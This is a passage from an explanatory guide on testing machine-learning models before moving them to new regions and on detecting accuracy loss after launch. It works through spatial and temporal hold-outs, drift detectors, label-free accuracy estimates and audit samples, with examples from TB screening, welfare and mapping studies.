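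A trial can run without affecting patients' care. Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* describes one at 12 breast screening sites in London, where an AI system scored mammograms in the background. Researchers monitored how many women it would have recalled for more tests and adjusted its threshold to suit local conditions. The same approach works for a replacement system, although the recall rate has the same weakness as the referral rate in TB screening.

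Some vendors run the software on their own servers and can update it without the clinic installing anything, as also happens with hosted language models. A clinic can detect these updates by scoring the same few hundred images every week. If the scores shift by more than the software's normal variation between runs, the software has probably changed. If the clinic also records the version number, machine and settings with every live score, it can find which patients the change affected.

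## How should a model be tested before it is used in a new region?

A vendor's quoted accuracy depends on which cases the developer held back for testing. If those cases came from the same towns as the training cases, the figure is a poor guide to accuracy in other towns. An office moving a model to a new region therefore needs two tests. One uses existing data to imitate the planned move, and the other measures accuracy on a sample of the office's own cases.

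### Ways to split the data

Suppose a welfare ministry has household records from 20 districts, collected over five years. In a *random split*, it shuffles all the records and keeps a fifth for testing. Nearly every test household then has neighbours from the same village and year in the training data.

In a *spatial hold-out*, the ministry keeps whole areas out of training. It can divide the map into blocks, train on all but one, score the model on the missing block, and repeat until it has tested every block. It can also hold out entire districts. In a *temporal hold-out*, it trains on the first four years and tests on the fifth.

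The ministry can test across regions and over time together by training on the first four years in 19 districts and testing on the final year in the twentieth. It must also exclude the twentieth district's earlier records from training, because otherwise many of the same households would appear in both the training and test sets with similar assets and income. This combined test is the closest to a real launch, since a developer's data usually come from another region and are older than the cases the model will be used on.

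| Design | Kept out of training | Deployment question |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | Randomly chosen records | How accurate is the model for more cases from the same places and years? |
| Spatial hold-out by block | Patches of a known region | How accurate is it in the gaps between sampled places? |
| Spatial hold-out by region | A whole district or country | How accurate is it in a region that was missing from training? |
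| Temporal hold-out | The latest period | How accurate will it be next year in the same places? |
| Region and period together | One region in all years, tested on the latest | How accurate will it be next year in a new region? |

For seasonal services, the held-out years should include some unusual ones, as with the monsoon forecasts.

### Slum maps of 12 cities

A study of slum mapping shows how much the choice of split can matter. Its main measure is the *F1 score*, which combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are correct, with recall, another name for sensitivity:

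F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model with either low precision or low recall scores badly.

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Slum Detection and Density Mapping with AlphaEarth Foundations*, used a Google DeepMind dataset that condenses a year of satellite and other data about each 10-metre square of land into 64 numbers. Their models used these numbers to predict whether a square contained any slum housing. The researchers tested the models on 69 combinations of city and year, first with a random split and then with a three-by-three grid of blocks.

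A neural network had the highest median F1 on the random splits, 0.763, but its score fell by 0.225 to 0.538 on the blocks. The simpler models' scores fell about half as much, by 0.127 for gradient boosting, 0.116 for logistic regression and 0.110 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees. This is probably because neighbouring squares look alike, and a flexible model can learn the appearance of one neighbourhood in more detail.

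The network still ranked first on the blocks, so the random split led to the right choice of model and only overstated its accuracy. In the German mine, however, random splits were also unreliable for choosing a model.

Hou and colleagues also varied the training data. These are the network's results on the spatial test:

| Training data | Median F1 |
|---|---|
| Same city, same year | 0.538 |
| Same city, all available years | 0.616 |
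| Other cities, same year | 0.500 |
| All cities and years, except the city and year tested | 0.523 |

On the spatial test, an imported model scores 0.500 and a local model trained on one year of data scores 0.538, so the transfer loss is only 0.038. The loss rises to 0.116 if the city has several years of its own data. Comparing the imported model's 0.500 with the 0.763 from the random split would put the loss at 0.263, but most of that gap arises because the random split is an easier test for the local model.

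Results also differed widely between cities. With several years of local training data, the median F1 was 0.759 in Karachi and 0.113 in Colombo. Slums cover 22.6% of the squares in Karachi but only 1.4% in Colombo, and F1 is lower where slums are rarer, even if the model's sensitivity and specificity are the same. A model with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity has an F1 of 0.80 where a fifth of squares are slums, and 0.31 where 1.5% are. Testers who compare regions should therefore report sensitivity and specificity as well as F1.

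The labels in this study came from another model, which had mapped slums from sharper images, so the scores measure agreement with that model's maps, including any mistakes in them.

### When a spatial hold-out is too harsh

Some statisticians object that spatial hold-outs make models look worse than they are. If a ministry has surveyed randomly chosen villages in every district and wants estimates for the villages in between, those villages will nearly always be close to a surveyed one. A test that holds out whole districts from training makes the model predict across longer distances than it will in use.

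Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, examined this objection by repeating and extending a simulation from one of its main proponents. They predicted forest biomass in part of the Amazon basin from samples with different layouts, and compared each test's error estimate with the true error across the map. Random splits estimated the error well when the points were scattered at random, but underestimated it when the points were clustered. Spatial blocks greatly overestimated the error for scattered points.

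One approach is to match the test to the model's intended use. The tester measures how far each place where the model will be used is from the nearest training point, then splits the data so that the distances between test and training points follow a similar pattern. The resulting split is close to random when the samples are scattered and closer to a spatial hold-out when they are clustered.

The matched test worked well in every layout except the one where the model was applied to an entirely new area. In that layout, every split overestimated performance, because no division of the training data could reproduce conditions that existed only in the new area. An office that imports a model is often in this position, so even a strict hold-out on the developer's data may overstate how well the model will do.

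Another way to match the intended use is to keep the test results but change how much each one counts. Suppose a model is wrong for 10% of households in towns and 20% in villages. If 80 of the 100 test households live in towns, the average error is 12%. If only a quarter of the households in the programme will live in towns, and the rest in villages, the expected error is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 20%, or 17.5%.

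The correction can also lower the estimated error. Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, studied models that map nitrogen dioxide, an air pollutant, across Germany. Half of the 503 monitoring stations are in the most densely populated 2% of the country, where pollution varies most and is hardest to predict. After the researchers weighted the results to represent the whole country, the estimated error was typically 15–35% lower than in ordinary random and spatial tests.

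Weighting makes the test results less informative, because a few cases count for a great deal. In the household example, the 20 village households carry three-quarters of the weight, so the 100 results are about as informative as 35 equally weighted ones. In Germany, the 503 stations were about as informative as 63 equally weighted ones. Weighting cannot work if the test data contain no cases like those in the new region.

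Both sides of this debate would rather draw a random sample from the places where the model will be used and check its predictions against the true outcomes there. Linnenbrink and colleagues consider this the only way to get an unbiased estimate. They also warn against using the same held-out data to choose a model and to report its final accuracy, since the chosen model will have scored best on those cases partly by luck.

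### Does the new region resemble the training data?

Before collecting any outcomes, an office can check whether its cases look like those in the training data. In *Predicting into unknown space?*, Meyer and Pebesma (2020) proposed a method that is widely used for maps and also works for other data. It identifies a model's *area of applicability*, where the model's tested accuracy should hold.

The method first puts all inputs on a common scale and multiplies each by its importance in the model, so that a difference in an input the model ignores counts for nothing. It then calculates a *dissimilarity index* for each new case:

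index = distance to the nearest training case / average distance between training cases

An index of 0 means the new case exactly matches a case in the training data. In one example, the nearest training case is 2.46 units away and the average distance is 2.29, so the index is 2.46 / 2.29, or 1.07.

To set a limit, the method calculates the same index for every training case, using the distance to the nearest training case in a different part of the split. Meyer and Pebesma set the limit at the 95th percentile of these values because, in 972 simulations, the average error inside that limit matched the tested error. According to *waywiser* (2023), a paper on a software package for assessing spatial models, the published version of the method uses a different rule. That rule sets the limit at the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the values),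 so two programs can set different limits for the same model.

In a simulated example covering Europe, the model's error in testing was 0.08, while its true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside it. The random forest's uncertainty, measured by how much its trees disagreed, did not follow the pattern of the true errors.

The area where a model's estimated error applies also depends on how the developer split the data for testing. When the training points were clustered, a random split gave an error of 0.021 and a spatial split gave 0.039, but the lower error applied to a much smaller area. A vendor that quotes accuracy from a random split should not pair it with a map of the area where the error from a spatial split applies.

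The method compares only inputs, so it can't detect concept drift. A household that loses half its income in a drought but keeps its tin roof and radio would still lie well inside the area. The index also depends on a single nearest case, which may be unusual. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes free software that calculates the index and can measure how many training cases lie nearby.

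Meyer and Pebesma also note that their simulated outcomes depended almost entirely on the inputs, so unfamiliar inputs caused most of the errors. The index will be less informative for outcomes such as poverty, which models predict poorly even in familiar places. They add that a case outside the area may still be easy to predict, since the index shows only that nobody has tested the model on anything similar.

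In *OT on the Map*, Zhang, Betti and colleagues (2026) compared measures of the difference between two countries with the accuracy a model lost when it was trained in one and used in the other. They calculated this loss relative to a model trained in the second country, using three image datasets, one with text captions. The best measures had rank correlations with the loss of 0.34 to 0.71, where 1 would mean that they ranked the country pairs by loss perfectly. Geographic distance was the weakest predictor.

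A model trained in a nearby region can perform worse than one trained farther away. *When local gains fail to transfer* (2026) tested models on a 2024 fire at Varnavas, in Greece, after training them on fires elsewhere. With the same Google DeepMind data as in the slum study, a model from the Spanish island of Tenerife had an AUC of 0.758, while one from the Greek island of Rhodes had only 0.616. Models that used simple satellite indices usually lost less performance when transferred than those that used the DeepMind data, which describe the land in more detail.

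An office can use such comparisons to rule out a clearly unsuitable model or to decide where to collect outcome data first. A good match is not enough to justify approving a model without local testing.

### What US census data show

The US Census Bureau's annual survey of households has become a standard source for studying what happens when a model is moved between regions. A collection called Folktables turns the survey into prediction tasks, such as predicting whether a person is employed. Each dataset has 255 versions, one for each year from 2014 to 2018 in each of the 50 states and Puerto Rico (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026, *SHAPSHIFT*). A researcher can train a model on any version and test it on any other.

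TableShift, a collection of 15 tasks, adds data from hospitals, schools and lenders. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, measured how far the accuracy of well-tuned standard models fell on groups missing from training:

| Prediction | Groups kept out of training | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Income above $56,000 | Regions | 1.3 |
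| Receipt of food stamps | Regions | 2.4 |
| Voting in a presidential election | Regions | 2.6 |
| Hospital readmission of people with diabetes | Sources of admission | 5.9 |
| Public health insurance | People by disability status | 14.5 |
| Next answer correct in a tutoring program | Schools | 34.5 |

In tests by Gardner and colleagues, models lost little performance when moved between US regions, compared with moves between schools or between people with and without disabilities. A model can therefore pass a regional test and still fail for a group that its developer left out. The figures do not show how often a move does harm, because the tests included only tasks with a measurable fall in performance. The figures also combine the loss caused by the move with the difficulty of the task in the new setting.

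The researchers tried 19 methods, many of them designed to cope with distribution shift, and none consistently beat the standard ones. Models that were more accurate where they were trained were generally more accurate elsewhere too. Accuracy fell more where the frequency of the outcome had changed more.

WhyShift, a third benchmark, gives more weight to concept drift. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined five datasets with 86,000 model configurations and found that changes in P(y|x) were the most common kind of shift. Accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points in 169 moves, and such changes accounted for most of the loss in 80% of them. In those cases, accuracy in the original setting was also a much less reliable guide to accuracy in the new one.

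*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) seems to contradict Liu and colleagues. On census data, it found that covariate shift described differences between states better than label shift did, while label shift better described changes over time within a state. But it compared only these two kinds of shift, and it tested which one fit the data better, whereas Liu and colleagues studied what caused the large losses. The mix of people may be the most visible difference between two states even if most of the loss comes from a change in how people's characteristics relate to outcomes.

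A model's error rate can rise in a new region because the mix of households is different or because the model does worse for the same type of household, and an office should respond differently to each. Suppose rural and urban households each make up half of the home region, and the model is wrong for 20% of rural households and 10% of urban ones. Its overall error rate is 15%. In the new region, 80% of households are rural, and the model is wrong for 30% of rural households and 10% of urban ones, so its overall error rate is 26%. The new mix alone would have raised the rate to 18%. The other eight percentage points come from the model's higher error rate for rural households in the new region.

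Giving rural households more weight in training can help with the three points. Addressing the eight points requires new outcomes from the region or an input the model lacks, such as whether a household owns irrigated land. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) develops this kind of breakdown for models with many inputs and demonstrates it on census employment data. The breakdown requires outcomes from both places. With broad groups such as "rural", part of the eight points could still come from a different mix of households within the group.

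Statistical corrections have not removed the need for those outcomes. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) used census income data to stress-test methods that estimate an average in one state from data on another. Its new methods improved on ordinary weighting, but their uncertainty ranges still missed the true value too often in several states, including California, New York and Tennessee.

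Restricting a model to inputs that cause the outcome does not seem to help either, although causes might be expected to work the same way everywhere. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) tested such models on 16 tasks in areas such as health, employment and social benefits. Models that used every available input were more accurate on every task, both where they were trained and elsewhere.

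### When only some outcomes are known

Past decisions often determine whose outcomes an office knows. A court can see whether people offend while awaiting trial only if it released them, and a hospital has blood test results only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. It can distort a test of a model even in the model's original region.

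Missing outcomes can combine with a change of population. In an invented example, a hospital has outcomes for half of its younger patients but only a quarter of its older ones, for whom the model is less accurate. Another hospital, with more older patients, wants to use the model.

| | Younger patients | Older patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the original hospital | 800 | 200 |
| Patients with a known outcome | 400 | 50 |
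| Model's error rate | 10% | 30% |
| Share of patients in the new hospital | 50% | 50% |

Among patients with known outcomes, the model is wrong 12% of the time. Correcting only for the missing outcomes gives 14%, and correcting only for the new hospital's age mix gives 17%. The true figure for the new hospital is 20%, which requires both corrections. Each known outcome needs the weight

(share of such patients in the new hospital / share in the original one) × (1 / chance that their outcome is known)

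This comes to 1.25 for younger patients and 10 for older ones. The 50 older patients carry half the total weight, so a few unusual results among them could change the answer considerably.

In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) develop a more stable method. They train a second model to predict how large the original model's error will be for each kind of patient, and average its predictions over the patients in the new hospital. They then use the weighted known outcomes to correct the second model's mistakes. The new hospital has to supply its patients' characteristics but not their outcomes.

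The method was tested on records from US intensive care units, using a model trained at one hospital and evaluated at three destinations whose patients differed in age and ethnicity. In an experiment with simulated outcomes, where the true error was known, the method had the least bias at all three destinations. Methods that corrected for only one of the two problems could be badly wrong.

On real laboratory data, the uncorrected error estimate for one heart marker was well below the new method's estimate at two of the hospitals. Patients who never had the test have no results to check against, so this comparison shows that the choice of method matters but can't confirm which estimate is right.

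The method depends on four assumptions:

- Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, those with known outcomes are typical of the rest.
- The relation between inputs and outcome is the same in both hospitals.
- Every kind of patient has some chance of a known outcome.
- The original hospital has enough patients of each kind found in the new one.

The data cannot confirm the first two assumptions. The first can fail when a doctor orders a test because a patient looks unwell in a way that the record does not capture. The second rules out concept drift, which the WhyShift results suggest is common when models move to new regions. In simulations that broke either assumption, every method, including the new one, became increasingly biased.

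The Ugandan TB programme would violate the third assumption, because it tested nobody with a score below 0.1. Weighting cannot make up for a group with no outcomes. Testing even a small random share of those people would have given the researchers evidence about them instead of an assumption.

### How many cases does a local validation need?

*Local validation* means measuring a model's accuracy on labelled cases from the place where it will be used. The number of true cases limits how precisely an office can measure sensitivity. For an expected sensitivity p and a margin of error d, with 95% confidence, it needs about

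n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

With p = 0.9 and d = 0.05, n is 138.3, or 139 cases after rounding up. If 2% of people have the disease, the office must test about 7,000 people to find that many. The toolkit from WHO for calibrating TB software rounds down to 138 and gives these totals:

| TB prevalence | People to test |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 27,600 |
| 2% | 6,900 |
| 5% | 2,760 |
| 10% | 1,380 |
| 20% | 690 |

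Halving the margin of error to 2.5 points would require four times as many people. Specificity is rarely hard to measure in screening. For example, a sample of 7,000 includes about 6,860 people without TB, enough to measure a specificity of 70% to within about one point.

A model that detects 125 of 139 cases could plausibly have a true sensitivity anywhere from 84% to 94%. A programme that must be confident of at least 90% sensitivity would need a higher measured figure or a much larger study.

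WHO's standard protocol is a cross-sectional study. Staff choose one setting and population, then invite everyone aged 15 or over who would be eligible for screening there. Each participant has an X-ray and gives one or two sputum samples, whatever the software's score. Staff also record details such as age, HIV status and previous TB. A study can include several sites if they serve the same kind of population under similar conditions. WHO cautions that the study may be too expensive where TB prevalence is below about 1%.

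A *case-control* study is much cheaper because it selects people whose TB status staff already know. For the same precision, it needs 138 people with TB and 138 without, or 276 in all. A programme can take the people with TB from existing records, if it still has their original digital X-rays and laboratory results, and recruit the people without TB as they arrive.

The recorded cases may differ from those the software will be used to find. Suppose the software detects 95% of advanced cases and 80% of early ones. If a fifth of the cases in a clinic's files are early, a test on those files will show a detection rate of 92%. In community screening, where four-fifths of cases might be early, the rate would be 83%. Researchers call this *spectrum bias*. WHO therefore suggests recent prevalence surveys as a source of test cases for community programmes, and clinic records for software that will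 sort patients with symptoms.

The study's designer chooses how many people with TB to include, so the share of flagged participants who have TB does not show what that share will be in the programme. Staff should calculate the programme's share from the measured sensitivity and specificity and a separate estimate of local TB prevalence.

A programme can also choose a design between these two, scoring everyone but testing only some. For example, it might screen 7,000 people, then test all 1,200 who score above a low cut-off and a random tenth of the other 5,800, for a total of 1,780 laboratory tests. If it finds 126 cases above the cut-off and one in the random tenth, that one case counts as ten because only a tenth of the low scorers were tested. The estimated sensitivity at the cut-off is then 126/136, or 93%. It would be 100% with no cases in the random tenth and 86% with two. This design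 needs about a quarter of the tests required to test everyone, but the precision of its estimate depends on a handful of low-scoring cases.

The study needs enough cases from each group that matters. If a tenth of the 139 people with TB also have HIV, the study can measure sensitivity for them only to within about 16 percentage points. WHO advises programmes that want a separate threshold for such a group to deliberately recruit more of its members. Staff should also confirm a new threshold on fresh cases, because a threshold usually performs slightly better on the sample used to choose it than on later cases.

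### Results for the worst region

A test report should give the accuracy in the worst region as well as the average, and it should break down each region's results by class, because a region's overall accuracy can hide poor results for one class. *An Integrated Remote Sensing and Machine Learning Framework for Mapping Hazard* (2026) describes models that classify land by the hazard from leached metals. When the researchers trained a random forest on three sites and tested it on the fourth, it was right for 73–75% of the map squares. But about three-quarters of the squares belonged to the higher-hazard class, and the model put almost everything in that class. At each site it recognised less than 3% of the lower-hazard squares, and at one it recognised five out of more than 12,000.

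*Open-access model for detecting openly dumped dispersed municipal solid waste* (2026) reports a more reassuring result for a model that finds dumped waste in drone images. The model's F1 was 0.927 on test images from its home regions and 0.867 overall on 25 new scenes from 19 countries, though individual scenes ranged from 0.718 to 0.968. Scores varied most among scenes with fewer than 100 labels, which suggests that chance explains some of the low scores.

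Some region will always score lowest, even if the model works equally well everywhere. Suppose its true sensitivity is 90% in each of 20 regions, and testers have 30 cases per region. There is a 78% chance that at least one region will have a measured sensitivity of 80% or less. An office that withdrew the model wherever it scored badly would often be reacting to chance variation.

The office can set a minimum sensitivity before the test and report an uncertainty range for each region. If the minimum is 80%, a region with 125 of 139 cases detected passes, since its whole range of 84–94% is above the minimum. A region with 27 of 30 detected also has a measured sensitivity of about 90%, but its range runs from 74% to 97%, so it needs more cases before launch. If a region's whole range is below 80%, the office should not use the model there at the threshold tested. Small regions may never supply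 enough cases alone. The office can combine those that use the same equipment and serve similar people, as long as it chooses the groups before it sees the results.

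## How can a loss of accuracy be detected after launch?

Once a model is in use, it keeps producing scores even if they are no longer accurate, and few products come with a plan for checking them. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found only 9% of AI-based health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after launch.

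Dolin and colleagues separate tests for a change in the data from tests for a fall in performance. The first kind can use inputs and scores, which every live system already has. The second kind needs outcomes, and it checks whether accuracy has dropped by more than the office decided in advance it could tolerate.

### Comparing recent scores with older ones

A *drift detector* is a statistical test that compares recent inputs or scores with those from a reference period. One of the most common is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every score s, it takes the share of reference scores at or below s, written F_ref(s), and the same share for recent scores, F_new(s). The result is the largest gap between the two:

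D = maximum over s of |F_new(s) − F_ref(s)|

With m reference scores and n recent ones, the test raises an alarm at the 5% level if D is greater than about

1.36 × √((m + n) / (m × n))

Suppose a clinic has 400 scores from its first month with a TB product and 100 from last week:

| Score | Reference scores at or below it | Last week's scores at or below it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34% | 25% | 9 points |
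| 20 | 56% | 38% | 18 points |
| 30 | 69% | 54% | 15 points |
| 50 | 84% | 76% | 8 points |

If no other score has a larger gap, D is 0.18. The limit is 1.36 × √(500/40,000), or 0.15, so the test raises an alarm. If nothing had changed and the patients were independent, it would still raise one in about 5% of comparisons.

The limit depends on the number of scores. With 50 recent scores it would be 0.20, and the same 18-point gap would not raise an alarm. With 10,000 scores in each period it would be 0.02, so a busy national service would get alarms for differences too small to matter. Staff should consider the size of the gap as well as the test result.

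The reference period also matters. In a seasonal service, a detector that compares July with January will raise an alarm every year, so it is better to compare July with the previous July.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test examines one input at a time. An office that tests 20 independent inputs at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. It could also miss a change in how inputs combine, for example if the shares of women and older patients stay the same but most older patients are now women. *Maximum mean discrepancy*, another common test, tests many inputs together by measuring whether recent cases resemble each other more than they resemble the reference cases. For images, where single pixels mean little, testers usually compare the numbers a neural network computes just before its final prediction.

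*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) compares free software for detecting distribution shift, using aerial images like those that drones take for search and rescue. The researchers trained networks to classify scenes from one image collection, then applied them to two others. One network's accuracy fell from 98% to 84% on one of the new collections, so there was a loss to detect. The researchers divided the new images into groups of 16, 32 or 64 and counted how many groups each detector flagged.

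Larger groups generally made the change easier to detect. The Cramér–von Mises test, which adds up the squared gaps between the two curves instead of taking the largest, had a high detection rate even with 16 images. A detector based on Hellinger distance, which compares two histograms, had a low detection rate with small groups. Results also varied between networks and image collections, so no group size was reliable for every detector.

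The study did not report how often the detectors flagged groups of familiar images. A detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%, so the detection rates alone are not enough to choose a detector. The researchers also tested methods that judge each image separately. The best of these had an AUC of 0.77 for telling new images from familiar ones. At a setting that caught 95% of the new images, it would also have flagged 85% of the familiar ones.

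Waiting for a group of images delays detection in a small service. A clinic that X-rays ten people a day needs more than six days to collect 64.

### Harmless alarms and silent failures

A drift alarm shows that the data have changed, which may or may not affect accuracy. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, trained a model to predict income from Californian census data and applied it elsewhere. Average inputs in Washington, DC, and South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts, but the model's error rate was 17.1% in California, 14.9% in Washington, DC, and 27.8% in South Dakota. A detector that measured only the difference in average inputs would have given similar readings for Washington, DC, and South Dakota.

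Missing a real loss of accuracy is more dangerous than a false alarm because nobody is prompted to investigate. Cao also used a model of commuting times to simulate a rise in errors that left the inputs unchanged. Two monitors were each allowed two outcome checks per 1,000 cases in normal conditions. The first checked outcomes only when the inputs seemed to have changed, and it raised no alarm in any of 500 simulations, each lasting 200,000 cases after the change. The second used earlier outcomes to decide when to check again, and it missed the change in only two simulations.

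Public services can expect both false alarms and missed losses of accuracy. A clinic that starts screening a younger neighbourhood may get an alarm even though the software works just as well there. A welfare office may get no alarm when a drought makes its model less accurate, because the recorded assets barely change.

Detectors that monitor a model's scores are still useful because they are good at revealing technical faults. They would have shown the change in CAD4TB's scores between versions 5 and 7 within days.

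### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Some methods go further and estimate a model's current error rate from its inputs and scores. *Importance weighting* extends the earlier correction for towns and villages to any mix of inputs, giving more weight to old labelled cases that are common in the new data:

estimated error = Σ w(xᵢ) × errorᵢ / Σ w(xᵢ), where w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

When a model has many inputs, staff can train a second model to tell old cases from new ones. If there are equal numbers of old and new cases and the second model gives a case a 75% probability of being new, that case gets a weight of 0.75/0.25, or 3.

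As before, a few heavily weighted cases may dominate the result. To limit this, *Entropic Projection Alignment* (Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weights as equal as possible. It divides each input and the model's predictions into ten ranges, then weights the old data so that the share of cases in each range matches the new data.

They tested the method on three kinds of change. The table shows how far the estimates of a model's error were from the true error, in percentage points. Error here is the average gap between the model's predicted probability and the actual outcome.

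| What changed | New method | Weights from a model that separates old and new cases |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of one input | 0.7–1.4 | 1.5–2.8 |
| One input and the frequency of the outcome | 3.1–6.4 | 9.8–24.9 |
| US state or year, where the model's error rose by 24–34 points | 5.5 | 16.7 |

The estimates were very good when only the mix of inputs changed (covariate shift), as importance weighting assumes. They were worse when the outcome changed too. In the real census data, the new method was still far more useful than assuming nothing had changed, which would have been wrong by at least 24 points. But an error of 5.5 points is larger than many losses an office would want to detect.

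Confidence-based methods estimate accuracy from the probabilities that a model assigns to its predictions. If a classifier is 92% confident on average, the simplest estimate of its accuracy is 92%. Modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, so developers first adjust the probabilities on old labelled cases until average confidence matches true accuracy. Another version sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old cases below it equals the error rate on those cases. The share of new cases below the same threshold is the estimate of the new error rate.

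The same idea can estimate sensitivity. Suppose a TB model flags 100 of 1,000 people, with an average predicted risk of 30%, and gives the other 900 an average risk of 1%. That implies 30 cases among the flagged and nine among the rest, so the estimated sensitivity is 30/39, or 77%. If the true risk among the 900 were 2%, the model would have missed 18 cases and its true sensitivity would be 63%, so a calibration error of one percentage point in the low scores would make the estimate 14 points too high.

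This is a common problem because models are often overconfident on common classes and underconfident on rare ones, or the reverse. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the confidence separately for each class and combines several measures of confidence. It reports estimation errors 43% lower than those of earlier methods in real-world classification tasks. The adjustment is still based on old labelled cases, so the estimate is reliable only if the adjustment remains valid after the change.

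Other methods look for disagreement between models. If several models fit the old data equally well but give different answers on new cases, the old data don't determine which answer is right. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) generate many slightly different versions of a model's final layer. They measure how often the main model disagrees with the version that differs from it most, first on samples of familiar cases and then on new cases. The method raises an alarm if the disagreement rate on new cases is higher than in 90% of the familiar samples.

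Nguyen and colleagues tested their method on tissue images from several hospitals, where accuracy was known to fall. It detected the fall in 89% of tests with ten cases and 99% with 50. On heart disease records from different hospitals, it detected a fall in 38% of tests with ten cases, 25% with 20 and 69% with 50, and the results varied widely between runs. They also followed a model that predicts deaths in hospital, which was trained on data from before 2018 and lost little or no accuracy afterwards. On this model, their method raised fewer false alarms than the other detectors.

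*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 variants of these methods on 18 sets of test images. Their average errors ranged from 6.5 to 14.9 percentage points. The table shows five of the variants.

| Method | Average error of the estimate, all test sets | Error on satellite images |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between models | 14.9 | 6.0 |
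| Importance weighting | 13.8 | 3.7 |
| Average confidence | 12.3 | 4.0 |
| Confidence limit set on old cases | 8.5 | 2.3 |
| Comparison with a general-purpose image model | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The best method differed between test sets. On handwritten digits, a version of average confidence was wrong by two points, while the method that did best on average across the test sets was wrong by 12. An office can't know in advance which method will suit its data. The test sets also contained mostly everyday objects, so the figures are only a rough guide to errors on X-rays or household records.

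### Why outcomes are still necessary

These methods have a basic limit that no improvement can remove. Suppose a welfare office has records of 1,000 similar households in each of two years. A drought struck in the second year, but the households' recorded assets are the same as before.

| | Ordinary year | Drought year |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded assets and household size | Same | Same |
| Model's prediction | Not poor | Not poor |
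| Model's average confidence | 90% | 90% |
| Households that are poor | 100 | 400 |
| True error rate | 10% | 40% |

Drift detectors, importance weights, confidence scores and measures of disagreement use only the model, the old labelled data and the new inputs. These are identical in the two years, so each method must give the same answer in both. An estimate of 10% would be right in the ordinary year but wrong by 30 percentage points in the drought. An estimate of 25% would be wrong by 15 points in both years, and any other estimate would be wrong by more than that in one of them.

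If two situations have the same inputs but true error rates of a and b, any estimate made without new outcomes will be wrong by at least |a − b| / 2 in one of them. Methods avoid this only by assuming that such pairs won't occur. Importance weighting assumes that the relation between inputs and outcome is stable. Measuring disagreement between models fails if every model learned the same outdated relation, since they will then agree on the wrong answer.

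The poverty models in Uganda failed in this way after the lockdowns. Visiting some of the households is the way to tell an ordinary year from a drought.

### Correcting an automatic proxy with an audit sample

An *audit sample* is a small random sample of live cases whose true outcomes staff check. It gives an unbiased estimate of the current error rate, but the estimate is imprecise because the sample is small. *Prediction-powered inference* makes the estimate more precise by adding a proxy, which is an inexpensive but imperfect automatic judgement of whether the model was wrong. The proxy might be a second model or, for written records, a language model that reviews each case.

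The proxy first judges all N cases. Staff then check a random n of them and measure the proxy's average mistake:

estimated error rate = proxy's average over all N cases + average of (true error − proxy's judgement) over the n checked cases

For example, if the proxy estimates an error rate of 8% over 10,000 cases, but is three percentage points too low on average in 200 checked cases, the corrected estimate is 11%.

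The precision depends on how much the differences between truth and proxy vary. If they have a standard deviation of 0.25, which means that the proxy misjudges about one case in 16, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.25² / 200 + 0.08 × 0.92 / 10,000) = 3.5 percentage points

The 200 checked cases alone would give a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.11 × 0.89 / 200), or 4.3 percentage points. With the proxy, the 200 checks are about as informative as 306 checks would be without it.

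A bad proxy does not bias the result, but it can make it less precise. If the differences had a standard deviation of 0.4, the margin would be 5.6 points, and the office would do better to ignore the proxy. A refined version of the method solves this with a factor λ, which sets how much the proxy counts:

estimate = error rate in checked cases + λ × (proxy's average over all cases − proxy's average in checked cases)

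With λ = 0 the proxy has no effect, and with λ = 1 the formula is the same as the simple version. Software can calculate the λ that gives the smallest margin.

Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, present free software for these calculations and test it on 568 conversations with AI assistants that experts had marked as safe or risky. The proxy, a language model, estimated that 65.5% of the conversations were risky, but the true figure was 52.5%. Ranges based on the proxy alone were narrow and missed the true figure. Combining the proxy with 100 expert labels gave valid ranges as narrow as those from 143 to 157 expert labels alone.

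That is a modest saving from a moderately good proxy. In simulations with a much better proxy, 500 labels were as useful as about 1,100 without it, while a proxy nearly unrelated to the truth saved almost nothing.

The checked cases have to come from the same period as the cases they correct. Merad and colleagues consider this the condition that users break most often, typically by reusing older labels. Suppose the proxy was three points too low last year but is seven points too low now. If it still gives 8%, last year's correction raises the estimate to 11%, which is four points below the true figure of 15%.

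### Choosing which cases to check

In a purely random audit, staff spend most of their effort on easy cases. In *stratified sampling*, they divide the cases into groups, or strata, for example by district, X-ray machine or range of the model's score. They then check a random sample from each group and combine the results, weighting each group by its share of all cases.

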